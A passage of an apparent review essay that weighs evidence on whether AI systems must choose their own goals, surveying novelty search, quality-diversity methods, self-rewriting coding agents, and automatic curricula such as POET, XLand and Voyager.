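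People don't have enough attention to make every choice, so they have to delegate most of them. But they can still name the disease to cure, compare a few dozen lines of research each month, and leave the daily decisions to the system. They can also delegate some of the judging to a model. *Review Essay* describes OMNI, a method from Clune's team that uses a language model in place of human judgment about what is interesting, on the reasoning that the model has learned from human writing on the internet. The model can work as fast as the system it judges, though it probably shares many human blind spots.

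Fixed rules have a poor record so far. Stanley and coauthors wrote in an O'Reilly article that even evolutionary algorithms designed to keep diverging soon run out of new things to find. This is a good reason to doubt the rules people had written by then, but it doesn't favor agents that choose their own goals, because none of them had matched evolution either.

Supposing that a superhuman AI could foresee steps that people can't doesn't help the premise, because such an AI could plan a route to a goal that people had given it. If it couldn't foresee those steps, it could do better than people only by working faster or having better taste in problems. Speed is a reason to delegate, but only better taste could justify more than delegation. Researchers can test whether AI systems have better taste by comparing the problems they pick with the ones that people pick.

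### Evolution as evidence

Clune says the learn-as-much-as-possible approach is the only one that people know can work, because evolution has already produced general intelligence. O'Reilly likens evolution to a single run of a single algorithm that produced all of nature. The example of evolution is hard to dispute as an existence proof.

Evolution took billions of years and a whole planet, though, and Clune says that an AI-GA would have to capture what made it succeed with far less computation. Nobody knows which ingredients those are, so the certainty that evolution worked does not carry over to a shortened version.

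We can also infer little from the single success about how likely success was. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that it arose in their own history, even if the same process fails on almost every planet where it starts.

There can also be more than one route to a result. Evolution produced flight without aiming at it, and people later built airplanes deliberately. The O'Reilly article argues that nature need not be the only open-ended system, just as birds are not the only things that fly. The same reasoning suggests that an open-ended process need not be the only source of intelligence. Stanley could reply that the inventors of the airplane already had engines, which other people had developed for other purposes. That is true, and it raises the question of where stepping stones in technology come from.

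### What the history of invention shows

Many of the famous stepping stones came from people pursuing a goal. Engineers developed radar to detect aircraft and ships, and used vacuum tubes to receive radio signals. Only the later use of these inventions in microwave ovens and computers was unplanned. So the examples support having many people work on many different goals and watch for surprises. They don't show that those people had to choose the goals themselves, and a government or an employer set many of them.

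Chance discoveries also tend to need directed work afterwards. *Review Essay* points out that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident but could not purify it into a usable drug, and that a team under Howard Florey did much of that work. Rutt similarly argues that the computer was only a few steps away by about 1940, and that the war gave people a reason to take them.

Some of the historical examples are flawed. Clune says that trying to lower carbon emissions a few hundred years ago would have been futile, since the first effective clean energy was nuclear power, which grew out of Einstein's daydreams about light. But hydroelectric plants were running decades before the first reactor, and waterwheels are far older, so someone looking for power without smoke could have started with water power.

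A larger problem is that the stories leave out the failures. *Review Essay* repeats accounts of three artificial sweeteners whose discoverers tasted them by accident, two by licking a finger and one by eating bread with unwashed hands. No one records the chemists who licked a finger and tasted nothing, or who poisoned themselves. Without knowing how many unplanned searches failed, we can't tell whether they succeed more often than planned ones. Suppose 15 of 20 great inventions came from 10,000 unplanned projects, and the other 5 came from 500 planned ones. Then about 1 in 670 unplanned projects succeeded, compared with 1 in 100 planned ones.

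Surveys that rely on memory don't solve this. In a study mentioned on The Jim Rutt Show, nearly two thirds of adults credited chance with some part of their career choice. But the study was about careers rather than discoveries, and people may remember a lucky meeting better than years of preparation.

A fairer test would start with a list of research grants compiled before anyone knew the results. Researchers would then count how many of each grant's valuable results fell outside its stated aim. A high count would confirm that people predict the uses of research badly. But the scientists would still have been working on aims that a funder had approved, rather than choosing their aims without limits.

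Scientists sometimes make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both developed the theory of natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the 1960s that this is the normal pattern in science. It fits Stanley and Lehman's picture well, since a discovery that several people make at about the same time has probably just come within reach of the existing stepping stones. It also suggests that one particular explorer's curiosity is seldom indispensable, since anyone who knew the same earlier work might have taken the next step, including someone working on an assigned problem.

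### Apollo and the question of distance

The Apollo program is the obvious counterexample. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked the United States to land a person on the Moon by the end of the decade, and in July 1969 it did. Stanley and Lehman reply that setting a goal works when the goal is modest, and that by 1961 the Moon had become a modest goal in their sense. According to *Review Essay*, NASA faced serious unknowns but could break much of the task into engineering problems. Nobody could have done that in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon.

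Apollo took far more work than the word "modest" suggests. New York Journal of Books' *One Giant Leap*, a review of a history of the program, says that 20,000 companies and half a million people worked on Apollo between 1961 and 1966, and that people mastered all of the necessary science and technology between Kennedy's speech and the landing. Inside Science's *What Makes a Modern 'Moonshot' Successful?* (2019) likewise says that public support and money made up for missing infrastructure and scientific advances. If a goal that still requires this much invention can count as one step away, the exception for nearby goals is very wide.

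Apollo also succeeded by a method that step-by-step search would have ruled out. An article in Communications of the ACM objects to X's use of the word "moonshot" for this reason. X depends on quick cycles of trial and error, and turned down one idea because the first prototype would have cost $200 million. Kennedy's program instead committed to the end result before it had the means to achieve it. When the first useful result is very expensive, a searcher who follows whatever looks promising at each step may never reach it, whereas a fixed goal can justify the expense.

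People can sometimes judge whether a goal is within reach before anyone achieves it. Otherwise the defense would be circular, because "within reach" would only mean that the project later succeeded. NASA's planners chose a crewed Moon landing as their goal in 1959, almost two years before Kennedy did. Some at the agency preferred the easier aim of flying around the Moon, and others saw travel to the planets as the eventual objective. They ranked these goals by difficulty without having reached any of them. Tom Kalil, who looked for modern equivalents of Apollo while working at the White House, applied a similar test when he told the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review that a goal makes no sense if nobody has any idea how to achieve it. He gave teleportation as an example. Stopping illegal deforestation, by contrast, became more practical once small, cheap satellites existed.

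How far the argument applies to superhuman AI therefore depends on how many of the intermediate steps people can already foresee. On The Jim Rutt Show, Stanley listed creating AI, along with curing cancer, as a goal whose intermediate steps nobody knows. That is a judgement about the state of the field at the time, and it can go out of date, just as an 1865 judgement that the Moon was out of reach would have been out of date by 1959.

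## Experiments on search with and without a fixed objective

Since 2008, researchers have compared computer searches that have a goal with searches that don't. They can run each kind dozens of times, whereas nobody can rerun the history of invention without goals.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four that showed the rough direction of the exit, and each network got one timed attempt. Some runs selected the networks whose robots finished nearest the exit. Others used novelty search, which ignores progress and selects whatever behaves differently from what came before:

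1. People choose a behavior descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarizes what a candidate did. In the maze, it was the robot's final position.
2. The program tries out each candidate and records its descriptor.
3. The program finds the k most similar behaviors, both in the current population and in an archive of past ones. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behavior. If k is 3 and the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the novelty is 4.
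4. If the novelty is above a threshold, the behavior enters the archive, so that the search earns little by returning to it later.
5. The most novel candidates reproduce with small random changes, and the cycle starts again.

A robot scores well if it ends up somewhere new, regardless of its distance from the exit. For example, a robot that stops in a familiar dead end scores badly even if the exit is just behind the wall.

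On a medium maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average and the objective-driven search about 56,000. The hard maze was much more deceptive, because robots had to move far away from the exit before they could reach it. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs and the objective-driven search in 3. Selecting networks at random solved it in 4, so selecting them by their distance from the exit worked no better than chance.

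Novelty search also did better at evolving a two-legged walking robot, though by a smaller margin. Over 50 runs, its robots walked 4.0 meters on average, compared with 2.9 for robots selected for distance. Its best robot walked 13.7 meters, twice as far as the best robot selected for distance. Lehman and Stanley argue that early robots all fall over, so selecting for distance favors those that fall the farthest, while novelty search favors new ways of falling until staying upright is the only new behavior left.

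In both versions of the maze experiment, people rather than robots chose the goal of reaching the exit. The program checked whether each robot had reached it so that the search could stop. The versions differed only in the rule for deciding which networks reproduced.

### Re-evolving the Picbreeder images

Picbreeder, the picture-breeding website, had no target, not even as a test for when to stop. A small network drew each image by turning each pixel's coordinates into a shade of gray or a color. Visitors could publish the images they had bred, and others could continue breeding from them. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images in seven years.

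*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) then tested whether the same software could find six of these images again when each was set as the target. A program took the visitors' place and selected the images that best matched the target's pixels and edges. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

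| Target | Generations to the original discovery | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The skull's ancestors included images that looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish. A program searching for skulls would discard all of them. Even when a program succeeded in re-evolving the crescent, its networks averaged 26 connections, compared with 7 in the original, because it had improved the match one patch at a time instead of finding the underlying shape.

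Comparing pixels may be a crude way to recognize a skull, but Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would do even worse, since it would penalize the donut and the dish more heavily. Their argument is convincing for measures of resemblance. But a program could also reward other properties that might lead to a skull, such as symmetry, and the experiment tested none of these.

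A harder problem is that the two searches had different tasks. Picbreeder succeeded whenever a visitor found anything worth keeping, whereas the program had to find one particular image. An undirected search would probably not find the same skull twice either, and Woolley and Stanley say that re-evolving it from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. They answer that we should judge an undirected search by its whole output, which also includes many other recognizable images, such as a car, a dolphin and a penguin. That standard is sensible when many different results are welcome, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a cure for one particular disease.

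The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a machine must choose its own goals, because people selected the parents of every Picbreeder image. In it, selection by human taste worked better than selection by a fixed formula.

### Why the descriptor matters

Novelty search needs no visitors, but somebody still has to decide which differences count as novel. Lehman and Stanley showed how much this choice matters by removing two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then reach endless new positions in the empty space outside without learning to steer around obstacles. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, and the objective-driven search solved it in 2.

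Novelty search could still work with a long descriptor. With the walls back in place, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position at 200 moments instead of one, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers, and the search did about as well as before. It also worked with a crude descriptor that distinguished only 16 areas of the maze, though it took about three times as long. When the descriptor was the distance from the exit, it did much worse, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots in opposite corners can be equally far from the exit, so the program treated very different behaviors as the same and lost useful stepping stones.

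A search that relies on a badly chosen descriptor can do worse than one with a plain objective. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, used larger mazes with several dead ends in a row. One of their descriptors recorded which way the robot mostly faced during each fifth of its run. Every search that used final positions made more progress than ordinary objective-driven search, but every search that relied on the direction descriptor alone made less, because a robot can face in every possible sequence of directions without solving the maze.

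The choice of descriptor therefore reintroduces knowledge of the goal. Final position works well as a descriptor in a maze because the task is to reach a position, and the experimenters knew that. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues more generally that the exploration and diversity novelty search achieves depend on the beliefs of whoever defines behavior. Nobody knows which descriptor would play the same role for general intelligence.

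There is also a theoretical reason to expect novelty search to work poorly in large spaces. *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux et al., 2019) argues that the method eventually behaves like uniform random sampling of the space of behaviors. This is useful because even sampling of behaviors is hard to achieve: a program can only sample networks directly, and many different networks behave in the same way. In a walled maze, even sampling is enough to find the exit. But if behavior has ten independent features with ten possible values each, there are ten billion combinations, and a search that makes 250,000 attempts, the limit in Lehman and Stanley's maze runs, can cover at most one in 40,000 of them.

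This theory describes the long run, and novelty search may have other advantages before then. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) hypothesize that it keeps favoring candidates whose descendants vary widely, even after it has reached the edges of the space. But *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that in practice novelty search can perform poorly when the space is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also reports that it gets lost in unrestricted domains, and has a person help direct it.

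### Quality-diversity search

Another remedy is to bring the objective back but limit its influence. Quality-diversity search does this by keeping the best solution of each kind instead of a single overall best. The simplest version, MAP-Elites, divides the space of behaviors into bins. It picks a filled bin at random, makes an altered copy of the solution inside, and tests the copy to see which bin it belongs in. The copy stays if that bin is empty or if it scores better on the objective than the solution already there.

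Suppose the task is to design a walking robot, and each bin holds designs with a different number of legs. The search keeps a slow six-legged robot as long as no other six-legged robot is faster, even if every four-legged robot is. If six legs later turn out to be useful on rough ground, the search can still build on that design.

In the mazes that Pugh and colleagues used, one quality-diversity method did at least as well as pure novelty search. It scored robots by their distance from the exit, the same measure that had misled the objective-driven search, but compared each robot only with others that finished nearby. So the harm came from making all candidates compete on a single measure of progress towards the goal, not from having the goal.

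Deception can still hinder quality-diversity search, however. In three of 20 runs on an easier maze, MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 of its bins, but many held robots that were still driving around inside the first trap. The bins were based on which way the robots faced, so a robot could fill a new bin without making much progress through the maze. Methods that used both facing direction and final position did better. People chose those descriptors and the measure of quality.

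### Agents that rewrite their own code

Recent systems apply the same idea to language-model agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that starts with a coding agent, meaning a language model together with a program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent can rewrite this program but not the model. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

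After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and picking the best.

The researchers also ran an ablation, removing the archive to see what it contributed. Each new agent then built on the latest working version, and the results were worse on both benchmarks. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent suggests why the archive helped. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them, though it might have found another route.

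But the ablation compares the archive with a poor alternative. If an agent always builds on the latest version, one bad change harms every later version. The result shows that being able to return to earlier versions helps, but not that keeping many different agents does. Testing that would require comparing the archive with a search that keeps only the best agent so far.

The follow-up has the same weakness. In the original system, people wrote the procedure that tells an agent how to look for improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite that procedure too, and tested the system outside coding. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, a formula for scoring movements, to train a simulated four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test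 scores over five runs.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| With a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros make the difference in paper review look larger than it is. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because the model couldn't judge papers. The 95% interval for the version without an archive runs from 0 to 0.560, so at least one run learned to use the format. That version also continued from the newest agent, whether or not it was the best.

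Both systems pursued goals that people had set. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its benchmark or its rule for choosing parents, and its developers suggest that a truly open-ended version would also change its tasks. Hyperagents states that its results come from fixed tasks and do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

However, the gains carried over to tasks outside the goal. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench had never trained on Polyglot, but it solved 28.9% of that benchmark, twice as much as the starting agent. A fixed goal can therefore produce skills broader than the goal, at least within programming.

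### When the evaluator changes too

Of these systems, the one in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to letting a search revise its own standards. It evolves agents alongside the evaluators that judge them. During each stage, one fixed evaluator scores every agent while rival evaluators develop in the background. At the end of the stage, the best rival replaces the current evaluator if it scores higher on a separate set of examples. The system then erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes judgements made by different standards.

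On DeepSWE, another software benchmark, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of the test tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluation. The search that produced it judged the agent's work with an evolving code reviewer as well as the benchmark's own tests. The underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 68.8% in a standard setup with the same low reasoning effort, and 83.0% with high effort. So the whole search improved the score about as much as raising the model's reasoning effort did. With more effort, the evolved agent reached 85.7%.

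Letting the evaluators change matters more when there is no benchmark. There is no automatic test of whether a research paper is good, so the system evolved paper writers alongside paper reviewers. A separate panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the resulting papers and 21.8% of the baseline's. Human scientists might not agree with the panel's decisions.

However, a new reviewer can replace its predecessor only by doing well on a fixed set of examples, such as human decisions to accept or reject papers. In some runs, it also earned credit for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted, which stopped reviewers from going easier on AI work than on human work. Iacob and colleagues use the fixed examples to keep agents and evaluators from drifting together towards standards that only they share. People therefore no longer write the standard of judgement directly, but they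 still decide what counts as good judgement.

### Simpler searches

In other work from 2026, researchers question whether language-model systems need archives at all. Most of this work concerns mathematical problems like those tackled by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of programs, has language models modify them and builds on the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, with two much simpler methods on nine such problems. One method asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other asks in rounds, each time showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. With $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and the second on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run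 per problem, so luck may explain some of the differences.

The way people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, an inequality where a smaller bound is better, AlphaEvolve and three other methods all improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, the three methods they tested all reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert hints also helped. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result in all three runs with hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

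Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested the comparison that is missing from the self-rewriting agents, though on mathematics. Their method keeps only the best program so far, asks a model for 64 or 512 edits to it, and switches to the best edit if that scores at least as well. It has no archive and no reward for diversity. This is the greedy strategy that fails in deceptive mazes, but here it often won:

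| Problem | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | Best earlier published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.6359831 | 2.6358628 | 2.6359831 |
| Erdős' minimum-overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 0.380876 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1.21 |

The circle-packing result beats the earlier record only from the eighth decimal place on. Finding it took under five hours on eight processors. Beck and colleagues also tried adding several ways of encouraging diversity and combining solutions, and found that none were needed.

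Greedy search probably does better here partly because a language model can make much larger changes. The maze networks changed by small random mutations, so a lineage in a dead end had to pass through many worse versions to get out. A language model can replace a program's whole strategy in one edit. If this is the explanation, better models will need stored stepping stones less often, at least on problems where one edit is enough to get out of a dead end. The poor result on sets shows that one edit may not always be enough, but asking for independent programs did no better there, so the lack of an archive may not be the cause.

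Other evidence is harder to interpret. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that predicts why each change should help before trying it. The agent achieved a top-ranked result with 2,100 calls to a model, whereas FunSearch, an evolutionary system from 2024, generated two million programs for one case of a mathematical problem. Much of that difference may come from better models. By contrast, *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an AlphaEvolve-style search to look for grids that contain as many ones as possible without forming forbidden patterns. Its success confirms that evolutionary search works, but not that it was necessary.

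Developers can also commit more fully to a fixed goal by training a model on the single problem they want to solve. TTT-Discover did this and produced the 0.380876 in the table, the best published score on the Erdős problem. TTT-Discover used a much larger model than Hill Sampling did, and Hill Sampling closed most of the gap after switching to a different model. When Beck and colleagues tried their own form of single-problem training on circle packing, the average program improved but the best one got worse. Training can make a model more reliable by making it less varied, which is a disadvantage when only the best result counts.

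### What none of the experiments varied

The maze experiments are strong evidence that keeping varied intermediate solutions helps when a measure of progress is misleading. The evidence from language-model systems is mixed and comes from coding, mathematics and a few other narrow tasks, so it cannot show what a system would need to outperform people across a wide range of fields.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent must choose its own goals. They varied how a search selects candidates, how much it stores and, in one case, who evaluates the results. Testing whether agents must choose their own goals would require comparing agents that do so with otherwise identical agents whose goals people choose, a comparison the island experiment also lacked.

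The largest improvement in the bound came from changing the problem by rewriting the inequality, which current systems leave to people. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the open-endedness of these systems is "confined", and they want future systems to change the setup as well. This is the most promising result for the view that AI needs to set its own goals, but a system that rewrote the inequality for itself would be choosing a new way to reach a goal that people had set, namely a better bound.

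## Experiments on human-designed and automatic curricula in simulated worlds

The searches described so far all worked on problems that people had set. In a simulated world, researchers can also vary the problems. They can train one agent on tasks that people arranged and an identical agent on tasks that an algorithm generated or picked, and see which does better. If the tasks people arranged work as well, people can keep choosing the tasks with little loss in performance.

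Few studies directly compare automatic curricula with human-designed ones. Most compare an automatic curriculum with tasks drawn at random. If the automatic curriculum does better, that shows the choice of tasks matters, but a human-designed curriculum could probably beat random tasks too.

### POET's obstacle courses

POET is one of the exceptions. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, had an algorithm invent obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while neural networks learned to cross them. It starts with one flat course and one untrained network, and then repeats four steps:

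1. It copies courses that their walkers can already finish, and randomly changes the gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness.
2. It tries a current walker on each new course and keeps the course only if the score is between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are hopeless or trivial. It gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. It regularly tries every walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

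A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. At most 20 courses are active at a time, and new ones replace the oldest.

Wang and colleagues first checked whether walkers could learn these courses without POET. They trained new walkers directly on five courses that POET had invented and solved, with five runs per course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because they lost almost no points by standing still but 100 by falling. Like the maze robots in the dead end, they would have had to do worse for a while before they could improve.

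The second comparison started a new walker on flat ground and made the course harder whenever the walker did well enough, until it matched a course that POET had solved. Walkers trained this way often reached the easiest of three classes of target course but failed on the two harder classes. Courses in the hardest class had gaps at least twice as wide as those in a standard version of the test, and ground at least 4.5 times as rough.

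People wrote the rule that generated the path but didn't design its steps, so this result doesn't show that human teaching failed. At each stage, every obstacle setting had an even chance of staying the same or rising by one notch. Unlike a path designed by a good teacher, this one never went back to an easier course or tried a different obstacle first.

The budget was only partly fair. Each attempt got as many training steps as POET had spent on the chain of courses that led to the target. But POET found that chain by exploring many courses at once, and the budget left out the steps it had spent on other branches. The targets also favored POET, because Wang and colleagues chose them from the courses it had already solved. They concede that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target picked beforehand.

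The experiment is more informative about transfer. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along without standing up. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. That walker then replaced the original on the flat course and eventually scored 349 points, compared with 309 for the original after the same amount of training. About half of POET's attempts to replace a course's walker with one from another course succeeded, and when Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

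Few people would have guessed that adding stumps would improve walking on flat ground, which supports Stanley and Lehman's argument that useful steps are hard to foresee. But Wang and colleagues did not test letting walkers move between 20 varied courses designed by people, so their results do not show whether POET did better because an algorithm invented the courses or because walkers could learn from several at once.

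### XLand and AdA

XLand, a three-dimensional world from DeepMind, offers far more variety than an obstacle course. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built its tasks by combining a landscape, a set of other players and a goal for each player. They wrote the goals in a small formal language of relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding". A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives its goal along with its view of the world and cannot choose its own goals.

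Most tasks in such a large space are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The training program therefore proposes tasks and accepts one only if it passes three tests:

- The agent rarely gets a high score on it already.
- The agent usually does better than a player that acts at random.
- The random player does badly.

For example, the program might reject any task on which the agent scores above 450 out of 900 in even one of ten attempts. It trains several agents at once, each with its own cut-offs. When one agent clearly outperforms another, the program copies the stronger agent's network and a slightly altered version of its cut-offs into the weaker one. This lets the program adjust the cut-off for tasks that are too hard during training.

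Removing this filter cut the agents' score on their weaker tasks by about 65%, more than removing any other component in that comparison. With the full method, the final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including hide and seek, which it had never played in training.

DeepMind's later agent, AdA, trained in an extended version of XLand where it had to discover hidden rules by experiment, such as which two objects combine into a third. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares random selection of AdA's training tasks with two other methods that draw from the same pool. One keeps tasks on which AdA's scores differ in specified ways from those of a player that does nothing. The other keeps an archive of the tasks on which AdA seems to have the most room to improve. Both did much better than random selection, and the archive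 did best. The researchers trained only one agent for each method, though they report that results varied little between runs.

Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks also did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million. AdA plateaued after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limits of the task space and the agent's network. They expect that with ten times as much computing power, AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended unless both grew.

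The XLand results are good evidence for automatic selection, but neither study included a curriculum that people had put in order by hand.

### Environment design and the trouble with regret

Environment design is a family of methods that treat the curriculum as a game between a student and a teacher, with the teacher building levels for the student. A teacher that simply tries to make the student fail will build impossible levels. Most of these methods therefore reward the teacher for regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the student's own score:

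Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ) − U(π)

Here π is the student's policy, θ is the level, U is the score, and π*_θ is the best policy for that level. If the best policy would score 0.9 in a maze and the student scores 0.3, the regret is 0.6. In a maze with no exit, both score zero, so the teacher gains nothing by building it. In theory, once neither the teacher nor the student can gain by changing strategy alone, the student's regret has a guaranteed limit in any level the teacher could build.

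However, the best possible score is usually unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduces PAIRED, which trains a second student on the same levels and estimates regret as the difference between the two students' scores. *TRACED* (2025) describes a later method, ACCEL, which stores levels with high estimated regret and makes small changes to them. ACCEL resembles POET but uses estimated regret instead of a fixed range of scores.

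*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined the estimates that newer methods use. One common estimate compares an agent's best score so far on a level with the score it now predicts for itself. The paper calculated this estimate for 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. The estimate did not pick out the levels that the robot solved only sometimes. If anything, it rose slightly with the success rate, so robots spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. A likely reason is that each robot sees only part of its surroundings and predicts its own score badly.

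They proposed a simpler measure called learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. p is the chance that the agent will succeed and have something to learn from, and 1 − p is how much room it has to improve. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores zero. In the standard version of their method, the program tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half the training levels from those.

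In the four-robot version of the task, the leading regret methods did no better than random levels, and choosing levels by learnability worked better than either. With one robot, every method had a similar average success rate, but learnability did better when Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels and tested each robot on the ones hardest for it.

When they calculated regret exactly for the single robot, using only solvable levels, it worked about as well as learnability, so regret itself was not the problem. But Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that training with exact regret can also stall, because the teacher may keep presenting levels on which the student's regret is high but cannot fall any further. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors and nothing indicates which. The best policy for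 that level opens the right door, so a student that can only guess will always have some regret. The teacher may return to the doors forever, although the student could still improve on other levels.

Newer work supports the criticism of regret estimates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds that current estimates fail to identify the hardest levels and work poorly for training a level generator, and proposes a better estimate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) replaces regret with learnability.

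The difference between these failures and the large gains in XLand probably depends on how often a random task is useful. Even a rough filter helps a great deal when most random tasks are impossible or trivial, but it has to be accurate to be worth using when many of them are useful. Rutherford and colleagues add that their method may become impractical in vast spaces, where random generation rarely produces a valid level.

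### Agents that estimate their own progress

A game of pure chance that an agent wins half the time gets the highest possible learnability score, although the agent will never get better at it. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this problem by using tasks without randomness. The alternative is to measure learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. If the rate rose from 20% to 50%, the progress is 0.3, while for the game of chance it stays near zero.

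Measuring progress on many goals takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to keep retesting itself on each one. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language-model agent to predict its own success rate instead. The predictor uses the model's internal representation of each goal, so practice on one goal also updates the estimates for goals with similar meanings. The agent compares its current predictions with those of an earlier version of the predictor, and most often practices goals where the two differ. It also picks some goals at random in case it is missing something.

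The test world was a text game about growing plants and animals. Gaven and colleagues gave the agent 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something the goal required. Only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind of goal, which requires the agent to grow a plant and a herbivore first. They trained the agent for 500,000 attempts, with eight runs of each method:

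| How the agent picked its next goal | Expert help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | Did not master every category |
| Progress measured separately for each goal | None | Did not master every category |
| Progress predicted with MAGELLAN | None | At least 90% success in every category |
| Progress measured for each group of goals | People sorted the goals into groups | Learned faster than MAGELLAN |

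The last row is the closest this research comes to directly comparing an agent's judgement with human knowledge, and human knowledge worked better. The experts had sorted the goals into five groups, with all the impossible ones in a single group. When the agent explored by picking a group at random, it wasted about one choice in five on impossible goals, compared with four in five when it picked from the whole list.

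But the help was unusually good because Gaven and colleagues had built the game and knew which goals were impossible. People who design a curriculum for biology or engineering will not have a list of impossible goals. MAGELLAN comes fairly close to the performance of the expert groups without one. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals partway through training, MAGELLAN did as well as the expert groups if the agent was already making progress on the hardest category. If the agent had stopped making progress, it found something new to learn sooner with the expert groups.

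An agent with MAGELLAN chooses which goals to practice, but people wrote all the goals and the tests for whether it achieves them. Gaven and colleagues also used a very small model by current standards, and they advise against applying their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) leaves more of the choice of tasks to a language model. Its agent plays Minecraft, a game with no set ending in which players gather materials and craft better tools. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, proposes each task based on what the agent is carrying, where it is, and which tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task. If another copy of GPT-4 judges that the program has worked, the agent stores it in a library for later use. After four failed attempts, the agent moves on to a different task.

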